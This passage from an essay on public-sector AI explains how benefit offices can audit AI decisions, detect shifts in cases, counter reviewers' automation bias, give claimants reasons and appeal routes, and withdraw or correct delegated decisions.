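SNAP, the American food stamp programme, already audits its decisions this way. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how each state draws a random sample of households every month, and how auditors re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and gather new information. The federal government then estimates each state's payment error rate, which counts underpayments as well as overpayments. From October 2027, a state with a rate of 6 per cent or more will have to pay at least 5 per cent of its benefit costs.

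The new interviews are essential because a file can be consistent and still be wrong. Chohlas-Wood simulated an AI system that flags discrepancies in files before payment, and assumed that it couldn't detect a job the applicant had never mentioned. Auditors who only reread the file would miss that job too. In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions started with high error rates. Checking the flags alone brought the rate below 6 per cent in 19 of them, though this number ranged from 14 to 27 depending on which errors the AI could detect. Adding a statistical risk model and ordinary checks of unflagged files raised the number from 19 to 26.

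If an office's auditors check 300 randomly chosen cases and find no mistakes, the office can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent (roughly 3/n for n cases). If they find three mistakes, the upper limit at the same confidence level rises to about 2.6 per cent. The precision depends on the number of cases sampled and hardly at all on the total number of cases.

A low overall error rate can still hide a high error rate in hard cases. In the earlier example, 800 of the 86,300 automatic decisions (0.9 per cent) were hard, and the AI got half of them wrong. A random sample of 300 decisions would contain about three hard cases on average. It would have a 6 per cent chance of containing no hard cases, and a one-in-four chance of containing none that the AI got wrong.

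A single sample is also poor at detecting change. At an error rate of 1.5 per cent, a sample of 300 files contains four or five mistakes on average. If parties disguised more hard cases and the rate rose to 2.4 per cent, the average would be about seven, but a sample would contain seven or more about 15 per cent of the time even if the rate had not changed. Over twelve monthly samples, the office would expect 52 mistakes at the lower rate and 86 at the higher one, a much clearer difference.

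The office can find more hard cases by sampling unusual files more heavily. It might count a file as unusual if it contains a value outside the range of the test cases, if it includes a letter about something the form didn't ask about, or if a second model disagrees with the decision. Suppose that 5 per cent of the files in the automatic stream are unusual, and that these include 60 per cent of the hard cases.

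| | Automatic decisions | Hard cases | Files audited | Hard cases expected in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual files | 4,315 | 480 | 150 | 17 |
| All other files | 81,985 | 320 | 150 | 0.6 |

The audit would now include about 18 hard cases instead of three. But the office can't simply add up the mistakes, because each unusual file in the audit represents about 29 decisions and each of the others about 547. If auditors found ten mistakes among the unusual files and two among the others, the raw error rate would be 4 per cent, but the weighted estimate for the whole stream would be 1.6 per cent.

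Weighted sampling makes the estimate for most of the stream less precise, because the office checks 150 ordinary files instead of 300. The office should never drop ordinary files from the sample altogether, since they include the hard cases that nobody has yet learned to recognise.

### Signals that the cases have changed

Between audits, the office can watch for changes in the cases. It should decide in advance how it will respond to each kind of change, because a manager with a backlog will usually find a reason to wait for more evidence.

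| Signal | Possible cause | What the office should do |
|---|---|---|
| More claims than usual just below a threshold | Claimants or staff are adjusting the figures | Send claims in that band with a recent large withdrawal to officials |
| A sudden rise in volume | Claiming has become cheaper, or one company is filing in bulk | Audit the additional cases as a separate group |
| More reversals on appeal | The AI has misread something that affects other cases | Recheck automatic decisions with the same feature |
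| Evidence of a kind that the test cases didn't include | New assets, new types of work or AI-written documents | Send these cases to officials until there are enough decisions to test the AI on |
| Fewer referrals, although triage hasn't changed | Hard cases have started to look simple | Audit more of the automatic stream |

Some bunching happens by chance. If each £250 band of savings below the £16,000 limit averages about 200 claims a year, a band will usually have between 170 and 230. If the band just below the limit has 320, people are probably reacting to the limit. Many of them may have spent the money legitimately, so the excess justifies asking about withdrawals but isn't evidence against any particular claimant.

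A rise in reversals is a useful warning, but a fall may only mean that fewer people are appealing. An office should count appeals and reversals separately for each class of case, because a problem in one class may not show up in the total. When HMRC's scheme of travel checks went wrong, calls about the scheme rose, but complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not. A single reversal can be enough to act on if the reason for it would apply to hundreds of other claimants.

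### Whether reviewers catch an AI's mistakes

Audits and reviews depend on people noticing when the AI is wrong. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamp rules. Caseworkers without help got 49 per cent right. The others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, which the researchers set to be between 53 and 100 per cent accurate. The most accurate chatbots raised the caseworkers' accuracy to 76 per cent.

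On questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, those who saw no suggestion got 38 per cent right, and those who saw a wrong one scored 18 percentage points lower. On the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds, so people gave up answers they would otherwise have got right. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They also rejected good advice, scoring only 65 per cent on hard questions when every suggestion was right. The researchers had asked them not to look anything up, so officials with a manual and more time might do better.

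How well people catch mistakes also depends on the kind of mistake. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The workers caught 82 per cent of errors in the digits and 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category. When finding the error required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission figure, they caught only 31 per cent. More than half of the figures in the scored part of the test were wrong, so officials who see one mistake in every seventy files may well be less alert than these workers were.

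At these rates, having officials review every decision may be a poor use of money. If officials reviewed all 86,300 automatic decisions in the earlier example, and caught 82 per cent of the AI's mistakes in simple cases and 31 per cent in hard ones, they would correct about 825 of the 1,255 mistakes. Nearly two-thirds of the remaining 430 would be in hard cases. At £40 each, the reviews would cost £3.45 million and prevent £1.65 million of harm.

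Reviewers may be especially inclined to accept a machine's harsh decisions. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of work with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10. The work deserved either 8 or 2, and the teachers had a list of which answers were correct. Some were told that a colleague had given the mark, others that an AI had. When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were still off by an average of 1.4 points if they had been told it was a colleague's and 1.6 if they had been told it was an AI's. After statistical adjustment, the AI label made the remaining error 22 per cent larger. The label made no significant difference when the mark was too lenient. If benefit officials behave similarly, they will be worst at correcting wrongful refusals, which usually do the most harm.

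Professional experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. An office also cannot count on reviewers to stop discrimination. The Joint Research Centre's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes an EU experiment on hiring and lending. The 1,411 professionals in it were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one, according to the European Commission.

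By contrast, *Man and machine* (2026) reviewed research on judges who receive computer-generated risk scores and found no sign that they rely on the scores too much. A field trial with 1,891 cases found that the scores had no effect, and another study found that their influence declined over time. But a judge who ignores every score isn't distinguishing good scores from bad ones either, and so gains nothing from the system while avoiding its mistakes.

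### Making review better

The easiest remedy is to tell reviewers that the system makes mistakes. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93 per cent of the people who had received a warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 82 per cent of those who had not. This doesn't show that they caught most of the errors, and the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong. Citron had earlier proposed training hearing officers about automation bias and requiring them to explain in detail any reliance on a computer's findings.

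Citron's second proposal rightly puts the extra work on officials who agree with the AI. Beck and colleagues found that people marked fewer figures as wrong when they had to supply the right one, although they also made fewer needless objections. Many offices probably discourage corrections in a similar way, by letting officials approve a decision with one click but requiring a form to change it. An office that wants real review should ask officials for a reason when they agree with the AI, and let those who disagree simply send the case to a colleague.

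Bonuses for accuracy made no difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment, but people sceptical of AI missed fewer errors. An office could therefore include some sceptics among its auditors. It can also test reviewers by adding files with known mistakes to their queue, provided it removes those files before any decision goes out.

For audits, the best protection is to hide the AI's answer until the official has recorded a decision. This also helps keep officials working hard at the task. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people tried less hard after seeing a confident AI prediction. Hiding the answer removes most of the time saved by using AI, so it suits samples and hard cases better than routine review.

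Any change to the review process needs to be tested against a control group. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a tool that drafts follow-up questions for officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. Results with the tool were substantially better than those in the office's past records, and staff rated it highly. But in a randomised trial on old cases, officials without the tool did just as well and took no longer. An office that compared only past and present results would have credited the tool with an improvement it hadn't caused.

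### Notice, reasons and a route to a person

Claimants can correct some mistakes that reviewers miss, if they know what the decision was based on. Citron wanted every automated system to keep an audit trail of the facts and the exact rule behind each step, and of who entered and assessed those facts. The benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no such record, so nobody could reconstruct their decisions. Citron also wanted agencies to publish the source code so that outsiders could find faults that affect everyone.

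An audit trail almost completely explains a rule engine's decision. When a language model applies a standard, the office can record the documents, instructions, model version and answer, but there may be no exact rule to record. The office should keep that version available so that someone who challenges a decision can have the same model run on the file again without the disputed fact.

The audit trail helps claimants only if they are told what it contains. In California, the notice that a county sends about a food stamp decision is often the only public justification for it, according to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025). A useful notice would list the decisive facts, their sources and any assumptions the system made, and explain what would change the result. For example, a mother who drove home from Dublin would know exactly what to correct if her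 notice said, "We have a record of your flight from Belfast but none of your return." People whose claims succeed need the same information so that they can spot mistakes before spending money they may have to repay.

Citron proposed that when American courts weigh the cost of extra procedure against its likely benefit, they should also count the benefit to future claimants when only an expert could find the fault. An expert's fee of £30,000 is out of proportion to a single £2,000 dispute, but if the same fault would cost 400 people £2,000 each, the expert could prevent £800,000 of harm.

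Whatever the law requires, claimants should be able to reach a person for free before their payments stop, without having to identify the mistake. The office should also record why people ask for a person, because similar requests may be the first sign that the same error affects several cases.

### Taking a decision back

A delegation should expire after a fixed period, such as a year, unless the office renews it on the basis of recent audits. Those who want to keep using the system then have to show that it is still safe, so anyone who wants to stop it doesn't have to prove that it does harm. The office should also repeat its tests whenever policy changes, as Citron proposed, and whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

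The office can take back only some of the delegated decisions. If an audit shows that the AI misjudges joint accounts, the office can send claims involving them to officials and let the AI keep deciding the rest. One responsible official should be able to stop automatic decisions at once, but restarting them should require new test results.

The office also needs people who can take over the automatic decisions. If each official can decide 1,500 cases a year, taking back all 86,300 would require 58 more officials. They would be hard to find quickly because the work can take years to learn. Magesh and colleagues mention a Californian unemployment official who still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that as AI takes over more of a task, its reviewers lose their first-hand knowledge of the work and become less able to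 see when the AI is wrong.

Officials who decide hard cases all day will keep much of their skill. The greater problem is probably training new staff, who would normally learn on the simple cases that the AI now decides. An office could have trainees and experienced officials decide 2 per cent of the automatic stream without seeing the AI's answers. In this example, that is 1,726 cases a year, costing about £69,000. If the office chooses these cases at random and has an experienced official check the trainees' work, the same cases can also serve as its random audit.

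When an audit or appeal uncovers a mistake, the office has to find out whether other people are affected. Suppose it learns that the AI treated a live-in carer as the claimant's partner because it misinterpreted the guidance. The office should immediately stop automatic decisions about carers and suspend any resulting debts. It can then search its records for similar cases and have officials decide 30 of them again. If only one or two are wrong, the original mistake may have had another cause. If 25 are wrong, officials should reopen all the similar cases.

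Reopening 1,000 cases at £40 each would cost £40,000, far less than the harm if most of them are wrong. Finding these cases is easy if the audit trail records that the claimant had a live-in carer. If that fact appears only in letters, a language model can search for it, but it may miss some of the cases it originally got wrong. The office should also use a different search method and publicise the mistake, so that anyone the searches missed can come forward.

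Those it does find shouldn't have to apply for a correction, let alone sue for one as Robodebt's victims did. The office should send them a new decision and pay what it owes, starting with people who lost their whole income. If the mistake was in a claimant's favour, the office should correct future payments but generally not demand past ones back from someone who reported the facts honestly and couldn't have known that the AI had misread them.
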